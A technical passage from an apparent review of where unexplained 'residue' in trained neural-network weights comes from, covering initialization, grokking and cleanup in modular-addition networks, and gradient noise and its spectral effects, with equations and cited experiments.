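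A more basic objection applies even when the law fits perfectly. Randomly rotating the initial matrix's outputs gives a new matrix with exactly the same singular values but unrelated entries, so no test that uses only singular values can tell the two apart. A random-looking spectrum is therefore evidence of randomness, but it doesn't identify which random process produced it.

The test on the gaps between neighbouring singular values is especially prone to this weakness, because very different kinds of random matrix all give the same distribution of gaps. The test is therefore a reliable way to check whether a matrix is random, but it can't show where the randomness came from. This also explains how the two papers can disagree about AlexNet's spectrum as a whole while its gaps still match the prediction.

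Thamm and colleagues provide an example of random-looking structure that evidently came from training. They tested the difference between the final and initial weights of their barely changed network. Because the network had no weight decay, the subtraction removed the initial values completely and left only the sum of the updates. This sum also had a random bulk. The gaps between its singular values matched the random-matrix prediction and most of its singular vectors looked random, although the singular values themselves didn't follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

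In that network the updates were much smaller than the initial weights, so the bulk of the full matrix was still almost entirely initialization. For networks whose weights moved further, the width of the bulk gives some indication of how much of it is initialization. The variances of independent noise sources add, so if training had contributed random noise as large as the initial weights, the bulk would have become about 41% wider. But noise half as large would have widened it by only 12%, which would be easy to miss in a fit with adjustable edges. The spectra therefore support the idea that much of the bulk in these small networks is initialization, but they don't show that all of it is. A researcher who has the initial weights could compare them with the final weights entry by entry. The correlation between two unrelated random 512 by 512 matrices is typically only about 0.002, so even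 a faint leftover would show up.

### Initial values that steer training

Initial weights can affect a trained network even after their values have decayed away. Suppose two neurons could each learn either of two functions. Slight differences in their starting values determine which neuron learns which function, and training then strengthens that assignment. After enough decay, the starting values are gone but the assignment remains. Retraining from another seed might swap the functions. This influence of initialization isn't residue, because it lies in learned weights that a good explanation would cover.

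Conversely, the weights can retain a trace of their initialization that has no effect on what the network does. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input by $ab$. Suppose the right answer is the input itself, so that training has to reach $ab=1$. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes. A network that starts at $a=b=0.1$ ends at $a=b=1$, while one that starts at $a=2$ and $b=0.1$ ends near $a=2.06$ and $b=0.49$. Both give identical answers to every input, but the second network's weights are still unbalanced because of where they started.

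Real training steps aren't infinitely small, and this gradually erases the record. Write $g = 2(ab-1)$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$. A single step of size $\alpha$ turns $a^2-b^2$ into

$$(a^2-b^2)(1-\alpha^2g^2)$$

Once the network fits its data, the true $g$ is zero, but in a more realistic problem gradient noise makes the minibatch estimate of $g$ fluctuate, with a variance inversely proportional to the batch size $|\mathcal{B}|$. The noise therefore removes the imbalance at a rate proportional to $\alpha^2/|\mathcal{B}|$ per step. Weight decay removes it at a rate proportional to $\alpha\lambda$, which is usually much faster.

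### Which training choices erase the influence

Das and colleagues tested how well these ideas apply to real networks. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes, and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times the standard size, in 25 steps. For each scale they tried five training algorithms and five batch sizes, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 6,250 networks. All of them trained for 300 passes through the data with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell.

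They averaged the test accuracy over seeds at each initial scale, subtracted the lowest average from the highest, and called the difference initialization memory. If training erased the effect of the initial scale, this difference would be close to zero.

With SGD and a batch size of 128, networks with the smallest initial weights classified 85% of test images correctly and those with the largest under 59%, a gap of 26.5 percentage points, although all of them classified at least 99.5% of their training images correctly.

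In a check with one seed, training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged. The two-weight example suggests why, since the sum of $\alpha^2/|\mathcal{B}|$ over all steps is about 0.0007 for 300 passes and only 0.012 for 5,000, which is far too small to erase the initialization.

Other choices made a large difference. The table shows results for a batch size of 128, along with the percentage of the initial weights that decay alone would leave. The percentages don't account for the gradual fall in the learning rate, which Das and colleagues also ignore.

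| Algorithm | Starting learning rate | Decay setting | Initial weights left by decay | Accuracy spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 26.5 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 23.8 |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 8.1 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.001 | 39% | 17.4 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| Adam | 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 99% | 4.7 |

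The percentages are rough because they leave out the falling learning rate. Including it would raise 39% to about 62% and 0.9% to about 9%. The rows with spreads of 23.8, 17.4 and 0.9 points each rest on a single seed. Still, for SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the influence of the initial weights' scale clearly disappears as weight decay removes those weights.

Under Adam, the retention factor did not predict the spread. Adam had no decay, so its retention factor was exactly 1, the same as for SGD in the top row, but its spread was only 4.3 points. The final weights still include the initial weights at full strength, but the updates have outweighed or cancelled most of the effect of their scale. The final norms are consistent with this, since networks with larger initial weights also ended with larger weights under SGD, whereas Adam brought them all towards a similar size.

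Batch normalization, which these networks use to rescale each layer's outputs to a standard size, is probably part of the reason. Multiplying a layer's weights by 25 leaves the rescaled outputs unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. An SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its steps are only 25 times smaller relative to the weights. Large initial weights slow SGD so much that the direction of the weights hardly changes before the network has fitted its training images.

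Smaller batches helped some algorithms more than others. At a batch size of 16, adding momentum to SGD cut the spread from 22.8 points to 10.9, but at 128 it barely helped. A well-tuned conventional recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training images) eliminated the difference between the smallest and largest scales at a batch size of 128 and gave the best test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. At least for image classifiers like these, the networks people would want to use are the ones that no longer show the effect of their initial scale.

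Bordt and colleagues similarly found that updates from training data can remain partly in the weights after their effect has gone. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of their 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times, and then continued training with four different decay settings. The model's advantage on those questions always faded faster than the decay products $\rho_t$, and it faded even without decay. However, their experiment tested data seen during training, not initialization, and they note that early data can also keep affecting a model indirectly, by influencing later updates.

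Das and colleagues varied the overall size of the initial weights and trained networks from ten seeds at each scale. The seeds changed both the particular random numbers and the order of the training data. With SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy typically varied by less than one point between seeds at the same scale. The size of the initial weights had a lasting effect on these networks, but their accuracy hardly depended on which random numbers they started from. However, differences in accuracy don't measure how much of the initial values survived training, which is what matters for the origin of a residue. Without weight decay, those values could still be in the weights, and a proof would have to bound them.

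## The view that the residue is unfinished cleanup after grokking

Some networks still contain weights that the usual explanation doesn't cover, even after training for so long, and with such strong weight decay, that no trace of their initial weights can survive. The best-studied examples do modular addition. They first memorize their training examples and only much later switch to a general method, after which weight decay removes the memorized answers. If training stops before this is finished, the remainder will look like noise to anyone who knows only the general method.

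### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks learned to represent each number as a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Adding two numbers means turning the hand by the first and then by the second. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so it ends at the sum modulo 113.

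The method uses waves of the form $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. It has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. The attention heads and the nonlinear layer multiply these together to get the waves of the sum, for example $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$. (How the nonlinear layer manages this was the question that Yip and colleagues later took up.)
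3. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrices compute $\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

One frequency isn't enough, because wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.962), but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

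This is an unusually complete explanation of the weights. The matrix that maps the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of waves at the five key frequencies, and subtracting them leaves a residue with less than 0.55% of the matrix's Frobenius norm. The embedding matrix also contains a sixth strong frequency, which the later layers hardly use.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues ran AdamW for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here each epoch was a single update on the whole training set. The networks soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

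To find out what happened in between, the researchers wrote the network's outputs as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and computed the loss after deleting some of them. The restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves of $a+b$ at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works alone. The excluded loss deletes only the key frequencies and is computed on the training pairs. It measures how well the memorized answers work alone, assuming that memorization is spread over all 56 frequencies and is barely affected by losing five.

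In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on a wider family of tasks. In their main example, the inputs are two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network must output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. The network uses a similar method, with small matrices in place of angles. It represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two, and compares the product with every candidate answer. Modular addition is a special case, because a rotation can be written as a 2 by 2 matrix.

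Both networks went through the same three phases, though the second took far longer. The last three columns describe modular addition.

| Phase | Epochs, modular addition | Epochs, rearrangements | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | 0 to 2,000 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | 2,200 to 87,000 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
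| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | 87,000 to 120,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

By epoch 9,400 the weights already contain the general method, but the memorized part still adds errors on pairs the network hasn't seen. Test accuracy jumps when those errors go away. If training stopped at epoch 9,400, the network would therefore have a working method but also enough residue to spoil its answers on unseen pairs.

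Cleanup sometimes happens in stages. One of Chughtai and colleagues' networks, trained with a different seed, grokked, levelled off, learned a second kind of matrix around epoch 100,000 and then grokked again. Some of their smaller networks dropped a simple, partly useful component of their method late in training and replaced it with a better one. So a network stopped partway through cleanup might contain the remains of abandoned general methods as well as memorized answers.

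### Why decay removes the memorized answers

The usual answer is that memorizing takes larger weights than the general method for the same training loss. Nanda and colleagues argue that the size of the weights needed to memorize grows with the number of training examples, while the size needed for the general method stays the same. Results from their other runs are mostly consistent with this. Without weight decay or other regularization, their networks never grokked. In the one run without decay for which they plotted excluded loss, it never rose, so the network kept relying on memorized answers. When the modulus was 53, which leaves fewer pairs to memorize, a weight decay of 1 was too weak to produce generalization, but 5 was enough.

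*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at $(w_1, w_2) = (-1, 1)$ and quickly move to about $(0, 2)$, which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. The loss gradient is the same for both weights, so it can't change the difference between them. Weight decay shrinks that difference, so the weights move along the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ towards $(1, 1)$, the solution with the smallest norm, which adds any two numbers correctly.

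If training stops when a tenth of the difference remains, the weights are about $(0.9, 1.1)$. The model still gives 2 for 1 + 1, but it gives 8.2 for 3 + 5. Its residue, $(-0.1, 0.1)$, is one tenth of the starting weights, so in this model the unfinished cleanup is leftover initialization.

In the modular-addition networks, the gradient must have been maintaining the memorized answers against weight decay until cleanup began. Under the decay settings of Nanda and colleagues, a quarter of each initial weight remained when memorization ended at epoch 1,400 ($e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$), but less than a ten-thousandth remained when cleanup began at epoch 9,400. Yet the memorized answers were still strong enough at that point to ruin test accuracy.

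Musat generalizes the example by proving that once a network fits its training data, it moves through the set of zero-loss solutions in whichever direction reduces its weight norm fastest. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network with enough weights to memorize everything, infinitely small steps and weight decay close to zero. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched the predicted direction best during grokking. Weaker decay keeps a network closer to zero loss but delays generalization, so training is more likely to end before cleanup is finished.

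This theory predicts the solution a network moves toward but doesn't identify which weights hold the memorized answers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the memorized answers are in the same neurons as the general method. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow during training, and the one that starts out largest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. While the network is memorizing, the weaker frequencies are still growing, and the mixture happens to fit the training pairs. Weight decay later prunes the weaker frequencies.

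He and colleagues proved that frequencies compete in this way for small initial weights, neurons that square their input, and training on all possible pairs. Their account of memorization and pruning is based on observations of networks that add modulo 23. If that account is right, a network stopped early would contain losing frequencies that came from the initial weights but grew during training, so it would not make sense to attribute the residue to initialization or training alone.

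They also found that the network first memorized pairs such as (3, 5) whose mirror image (5, 3) was also in the training set. Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it memorized those too. A remnant of memorization should therefore be related to which pairs the training set contained, even if it looks random to someone who doesn't know which pairs those were.

### What sets the pace

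Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain why a network keeps changing after it gets every training example right. Weight decay prevents it from matching its targets exactly. For each pattern in the targets, the fraction that the network fails to reproduce after the initial fit is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily the network's current features can produce the pattern, $\lambda$ is the suitably scaled decay setting, and $D$ says how fast the outputs grow with the weights (doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by $2^D$). If $\Lambda$ is 99 times $D\lambda$, 1% of the pattern is missing. If the two are equal, half is missing. This remaining error, which is an error in the outputs and shouldn't be confused with a residue in the weights, then drives the growth of features that suit the task.

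According to the theory, the delay before generalization is proportional to $1/(\alpha\lambda)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues tested this on an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and decay strengths and found the predicted scaling. With too much decay, the networks stopped generalizing, and with still more they couldn't fit their training data. The derivation requires squared error, a decay penalty inside the loss, and a network in which scaling the weights scales the outputs, such as a ReLU network without biases. Transformers tested on a smaller grid followed the same rule, although they don't meet the last condition.

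The rule is useful only for comparing runs on the same task. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues both used $\alpha\lambda = 0.001$, yet cleanup began at epoch 9,400 in one case and 87,000 in the other. The scaling also isn't strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because linear models whose features never change show it too, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether cleanup ever finishes

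If the gradient stopped maintaining the memorized weights when cleanup began, weight decay alone would shrink them to 1% of their size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup in the modular-addition run, and by a further factor of 200 billion by epoch 40,000. Lack of time therefore can't explain the residue at the end of that run, unless something continued to oppose decay.

The loss itself could do this. These networks minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the right output leads each of the 112 others by $m$, the loss is about $112e^{-m}$, which gets very small but never reaches zero. The main network's final test loss of $2.4\times10^{-7}$ corresponds to a lead of about 20. Anything that increases the lead on the training pairs still lowers the training loss a little, including a memorized answer. Suppose that a weight $v$ adds $cv$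 to the lead on the training pairs. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$ in the loss, the two forces balance at

$$v = \frac{112\,c\,e^{-m}}{\lambda}$$

So the memorized part shrinks as the general method gets more confident, but it doesn't disappear. AdamW rescales gradients, so a weak but steady gradient may support a larger weight than this formula suggests. Nanda and colleagues describe the same balance in words and call their evidence for it only suggestive.

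Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the main network's outputs cut its test loss by 70%, to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. The deleted outputs did harm, but very little, since the typical probability of the right answer rose only from 0.99999976 to 0.99999993. The full test loss was 3.3 times the loss after deletion in this network, and 3.4 to 3.9 times in four others with different seeds. Cleanup happened at different times in the five networks. If training had ended before cleanup finished, the networks that started it later should have had more left to remove, so the similar ratios fit a stable balance better than unfinished cleanup.

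The leftovers could also be a side effect of the general method. In the main rearrangement network of Chughtai and colleagues, the general method accounts for essentially all of the matrices that read the inputs, but leaves about 6% of the output matrix unexplained. Removing that 6% lowered the loss by 12%, and keeping only that 6% left the network performing no better than chance. Weight decay shrinks all these matrices at the same rate, so if it had just been too slow, we would expect leftovers in the input matrices too. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to the neurons, which can only approximate a multiplication and produce extra terms that the output matrix picks up.

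He and colleagues calculated the outputs for an extreme case, an idealized network in which every weight is a clean wave and nothing is left over from memorization. The outputs still have false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the output is highest at 8, but there are smaller peaks at 6 and 10. Untidy outputs can therefore come from clean weights, so the 70% improvement doesn't show that the trained network still contained memorized answers.

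Deleting the leftovers doesn't always help either. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers to add modulo 113 and kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that the general method uses. The average loss rose about 80,000-fold, from $2.7\times10^{-7}$ to 0.02, which is still small. This may be because their list of key frequencies missed some weaker ones that the networks were using.

Good test results don't require tidy weights. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. Two of the three networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 reached test losses below $10^{-8}$, better than the main network, although their embedding matrices were spread over many frequencies. Their embeddings had a Gini coefficient of about 0.25, compared with roughly 0.55 to 0.8 for networks trained with decay. The coefficient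 is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and 1 when a single frequency dominates. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training, and that dropout requires redundancy. The initial weights are a simpler contributor, because they are spread over all frequencies and nothing automatically shrinks them without decay.

### Answers that have to stay memorized

In all these experiments the training labels were correct, so the general method could eventually replace every memorized answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaced 10% of the training labels with random numbers. No rule predicts those labels, so a network can only fit them by memorizing them.

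With no weight decay, the networks learned all the training labels, right and wrong, and got every test pair wrong. With a decay setting of 0.0001, they scored almost 100% on the correctly labelled pairs, the randomly labelled pairs and the test pairs, which means they were using both memorization and the general method. At 0.0005 they generalized well but forgot the random labels, and at 0.001 they couldn't learn the task.

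The word "unfinished" doesn't fit the networks trained at 0.0001 well. There is no obvious reason why further training at the same setting would remove the memorized labels, since losing them would raise the training loss. Because the labels are random, a complete description of the weights that store them can't be much shorter than a list of the exceptions. A researcher who explains the network as "it adds the two numbers" would count those weights as part of the residue, and most of what they hold would be structureless. Yet they determine the network's answers on about a tenth of its training pairs, an effect that testing only on correct sums would miss.

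It is less clear where the network stores such answers. Wang and colleagues found that most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few grew and came to be dominated by one frequency. The correctly labelled pairs accounted for nearly all of that growth, which suggests that other neurons hold the exceptions. Earlier studies they cite also found that separate parts of a network memorize and generalize. He and colleagues instead place memorization and the general method in the same neurons, but their training data had no random labels.

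### Networks that never grok

Nanda et al. and Chughtai et al. used the full training set for every update, so small batches added no random error, and weight decay had wiped out the initial values. The remaining possible sources of residue are memorized answers that the gradient still maintains, side effects of the general method, and perhaps rounding errors. Rounding isn't always negligible, because Nanda et al. could trigger sudden instabilities in a one-layer network just by computing its loss less precisely.

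But many networks never go through these phases. When Nanda and colleagues put at least 60% of all pairs in the training set, their networks generalized immediately. This allows a direct comparison, though with only one network for each training set size. The two networks that grokked, trained on 40% and 50% of the pairs, had embeddings that scored 0.76 and 0.75 on the Gini scale. The four that generalized immediately scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The waves of the general method left 5% to 9% of the variance in the outputs unexplained in the networks that grokked, and 1% to 36% in the others. Skipping the memorization phase evidently didn't guarantee a cleaner network, so at least some of the residue in modular-addition networks must have another source.

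On three other tasks, including five-digit addition, grokking disappeared when the researchers generated new examples at every step. The network then almost never saw the same example twice, so it gained nothing from memorizing. Grokking reappeared when the researchers limited the training set to 512 or 700 examples.

The Max-of-K transformers were trained under similar conditions. Their training sequences were drawn at random from a set so large that about 99% of those drawn would have appeared only once. Weight decay at the default setting would have been too weak to remove anything the networks had memorized, but with so little repetition there was almost nothing worth memorizing. Unfinished cleanup is therefore a poor explanation for the residue that weakened the proofs about these networks.

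A looser version of the view might still apply. The competition that He and colleagues describe also occurs when a network trains on every possible pair and memorizing gives no advantage, so losing candidates for the general method can exist without grokking. A Max-of-K network could likewise contain early mechanisms for comparing numbers that it later stopped using and that weight decay was too weak to erase. Finding them would require weights saved during training, to see whether parts of the final residue were once larger and did something useful.

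## The view that the residue comes from gradient noise and finite training

Most networks, including the Max-of-K transformers, learn from small batches, unlike the modular-addition networks that grokked. Each batch pushes the weights slightly off course, and training stops after a limited number of steps. On this view, the residue consists of the batch errors that later steps hadn't corrected and whatever the network hadn't finished learning.

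### One weight near its best value

Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero, and suppose the loss near that value is $\tfrac12hw^2$. The number $h$ is the curvature, which is large if the loss rises steeply on both sides. The true gradient is $hw$, but a batch gives $hw+\xi$, where the error $\xi$ averages zero. Its variance is $v/|\mathcal{B}|$, where $v$ is the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. A step of plain gradient descent then gives

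$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha h)\,w - \alpha\xi$$

So each step shrinks the weight and adds a fresh error. After $T$ steps, a weight that started at $w_0$ is on average at $(1-\alpha h)^T w_0$. Its variance $s$ becomes $(1-\alpha h)^2s + \alpha^2v/|\mathcal{B}|$ at each step, because the variances of independent errors add. It stops changing when

$$s = \frac{\alpha\,v/|\mathcal{B}|}{h\,(2-\alpha h)}$$

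Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the general version for many weights. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, had earlier treated the steps as infinitely small, which replaces the bracket with 2. This makes little difference when $\alpha h$ is small. The exact variance is 5% larger than this approximation gives at $\alpha h = 0.1$ and twice as large at 1. At 2, the weight overshoots so far that it never settles. A momentum of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about ten.

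Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, each batch has 100 examples, and the weight starts at 0.3. In a steep direction, with $h = 10$ and $v = 10$, the starting value's contribution to the weight falls below 0.00001 within 100 steps. From then on, the weight fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. In a flat direction, with $h = 0.001$, 0.27 of the original 0.3 remains after 10,000 steps.

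The same slowness also delays what the network is supposed to learn. If the best value in the flat direction were 1 and the weight started at 0, it would reach only about 0.1 in 10,000 steps. An explanation that put this weight at 1 would leave a residue of about −0.9. This part of the residue comes only from finite training, so larger batches wouldn't reduce it.

### Why flat directions have little noise

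In a real network, the curvature is a large matrix called the Hessian. This matrix has perpendicular directions, each of which combines many weights and has its own curvature. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, it would matter most in the flat ones, where almost nothing pulls the weights back. In the example, the errors in the flat direction would add up to about 0.30 over 10,000 steps, as much as the initial value.

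But gradient noise is usually much weaker in flat directions. To see why, suppose a model predicts $wa$ from an input $a$, its mistakes $e$ are independent of $a$, and its loss is $e^2/2$. One example's gradient then has size $ea$, so $v$ is the average of $e^2$ times the average of $a^2$, while the curvature is the average of $a^2$. An input that is nearly always close to zero therefore produces little curvature and little noise. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) found that the noise in deep networks was also approximately proportional to the Hessian.

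Near a good solution, a common approximation sets $v$ equal to $h$ when the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability. Liu and colleagues call it somewhat crude. It simplifies the variance to

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|\,(2-\alpha h)} \approx \frac{\alpha}{2|\mathcal{B}|}$$

Given enough time, the weights fluctuate by about the same amount in every direction, almost regardless of curvature, and one can calculate this amount from the training settings. The entries of a weight matrix would then contain independent errors of equal size, so the residue would have strictly no structure.

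Flat directions take a long time to get there, however:

| | Steep direction | Flat direction, equal noise | Flat direction, noise proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Initial value left after 10,000 steps | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Typical noise after 10,000 steps | 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Typical noise eventually | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.007 |

The last column is more realistic for plain gradient descent. Without weight decay, the flat weight barely moves, and nearly all of its residue is left over from initialization. Gradient noise contributes more than the initial value only where the curvature is high enough to have erased that value, above about 0.04 in this example. If no training example affects a direction, that direction has neither curvature nor noise, and the weight stays exactly where it started.

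Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, measured an even stronger dependence on curvature. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to read handwritten digits, and late in training followed the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten passes through the data. They defined the flatness of each main direction of movement as the width of the region in which the loss stays within a factor of $e$ of its minimum. The variance fell roughly as the fourth power of this width, so a direction twice as flat had about a sixteenth of the variance. This is the opposite of how a constantly jostled ball behaves, since the ball wanders further in a wide bowl than in a narrow one.

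More than 90% of the movement outside the leading direction was in about 35 directions. A residue made of such movements wouldn't look like independent random entries, since someone who knew the directions could describe most of it with 35 numbers instead of 2,500. In the leading direction, the weights drifted steadily instead of wandering. This drift was unfinished learning, and it kept increasing the gap between the right output and the wrong ones.

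### Errors that cancel within an epoch

The calculation so far assumes that the errors in different batches are independent, but most training programs shuffle the data and then use every example once per epoch. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how this correlates the errors. If the weights stayed fixed for an epoch, the batch errors would add up to zero, because the batch gradients average to the full gradient. An error in one direction therefore makes opposite errors later in the epoch slightly more likely. With $M$ batches per epoch, two errors in the same epoch have a correlation of $-1/(M-1)$.

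This hardly matters in steep directions, where the weight has recovered from each error long before the compensating ones arrive. In flat directions the weight still carries all the earlier errors, so they cancel. The boundary is at a curvature of

$$h_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\mu)}{\alpha M}$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum. Below it, the variance is smaller than the earlier formula predicts by a factor of $h/h_{\text{cross}}$. In the example, with 500 batches per epoch and no momentum, the boundary is at 0.6. The eventual noise in the flat direction drops from 0.007 to 0.0003, about a thousandth of the initial value that remains there.

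Kühn and Rosenow tested the prediction on LeNet, an image classifier with about 137,000 weights. They trained it for 100 epochs of 1,000 batches, then followed its weights for another 20 epochs along the 5,000 steepest directions. Below the boundary, at about 0.43, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1. Above it, the variance was roughly constant. Feng and Tu had found a much steeper relation, which Kühn and Rosenow attribute to the distortion caused by calculating the main directions of movement from a short stretch of training.

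LeNet's weights were still moving at a nearly constant speed during those 20 epochs, even though its training accuracy was 100%. Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before calculating variances. A researcher who has only the final weights can't do that, so a residue calculated from them would include whatever distance the weights still had to drift.

The cancellation depends on reusing data. The Max-of-K networks trained on newly drawn random sequences, so their batch errors were independent. Language models that see most of their training text only once don't benefit much from the cancellation either.

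### From single weights to singular values

Random errors in a matrix tend to push its singular values apart. For example, this matrix has two equal eigenvalues when $\varepsilon$ is zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any nonzero $\varepsilon$ splits the eigenvalues into $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. In 1962, the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that when a matrix's entries keep changing at random, its eigenvalues move like jostled particles that repel each other. This is called Dyson Brownian motion.

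Aarts and colleagues argued that training on batches does the same to the eigenvalues $x_i$ of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squared singular values of a weight matrix. In one step, each changes according to

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha K_i + \frac{\alpha^2}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{g_i^2}{x_i-x_j} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{B}|}}\sqrt{2}\,g_i\,\eta_i$$

The term with $K_i$ is the pull of the loss, and the sum is the repulsion. The last term is random noise, where $\eta_i$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and $g_i$ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes this derivation as heuristic. The derivation predicts that once the eigenvalues settle, the learning rate and batch size affect their distribution only through the ratio $\alpha/|\mathcal{B}|$. Near a minimum,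 the variance of each eigenvalue matches the formula for a single weight when $\alpha h$ is small.

Aarts and colleagues tested this on Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machines, simple two-layer models that learn a probability distribution and whose ideal weights are easy to calculate. Each machine had ten units per layer and ten values to learn, eight of which formed four equal pairs. They trained 7,500 machines at each setting, with learning rates $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes $|\mathcal{B}|$ from 4 to 64. The machines learned each pair as two separate values, and the average gap was proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/|\mathcal{B}|}$. Gradient noise therefore distorts the learned singular values as well as adding a random bulk around them. If someone explained such a machine by its ideal values, the residue would include this distortion.

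In their other test, Aarts and colleagues trained a small matrix to copy a fixed teacher matrix, and the noise almost disappeared. As the copy improved, the error on every example approached zero, so different batches gave nearly the same gradient. They had to add noise artificially to study the effect. *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD*, by Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, also emphasizes that the strength of the noise depends on the current values of the weights. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly should therefore end with little new gradient noise, although errors from earlier in training may remain in flat directions.

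### What pure noise would look like

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derived a similar equation for the singular values, assuming equal noise in all directions. When the loss gradient is negligible, their analysis gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, so accumulated batch errors can produce the same bulk as random initial weights.

When the loss does pull on the weights, they predict that the singular values $\sigma$ of an $m \times n$ matrix have a density proportional to

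$$\sigma^{(m-n+1)/2}\,e^{-c\sigma^2}$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the learning rate, the noise and the strength of the pull. They present this as an explanation of the long tails that Martin and Mahoney found in large networks. But the exponential factor makes very large singular values much rarer than in a power-law tail. Their own fit to a trained network underpredicted the counts significantly, which they attribute to unequal noise. They also interpret the values beyond the random range as learned features, which seems a simpler explanation of the tail. Noise is a better candidate for the bulk.

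Whether initialization or noise dominates also depends on the training settings. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) mapped this dependence for a small network that learned to imitate a random teacher network. They copied the outer layers from the teacher and trained only the 16-by-32 middle matrix for 100,000 steps. They varied $\alpha/|\mathcal{B}|$ from 1/32 to 64, along with the scale of the initial weights, and trained 100 networks for each combination.

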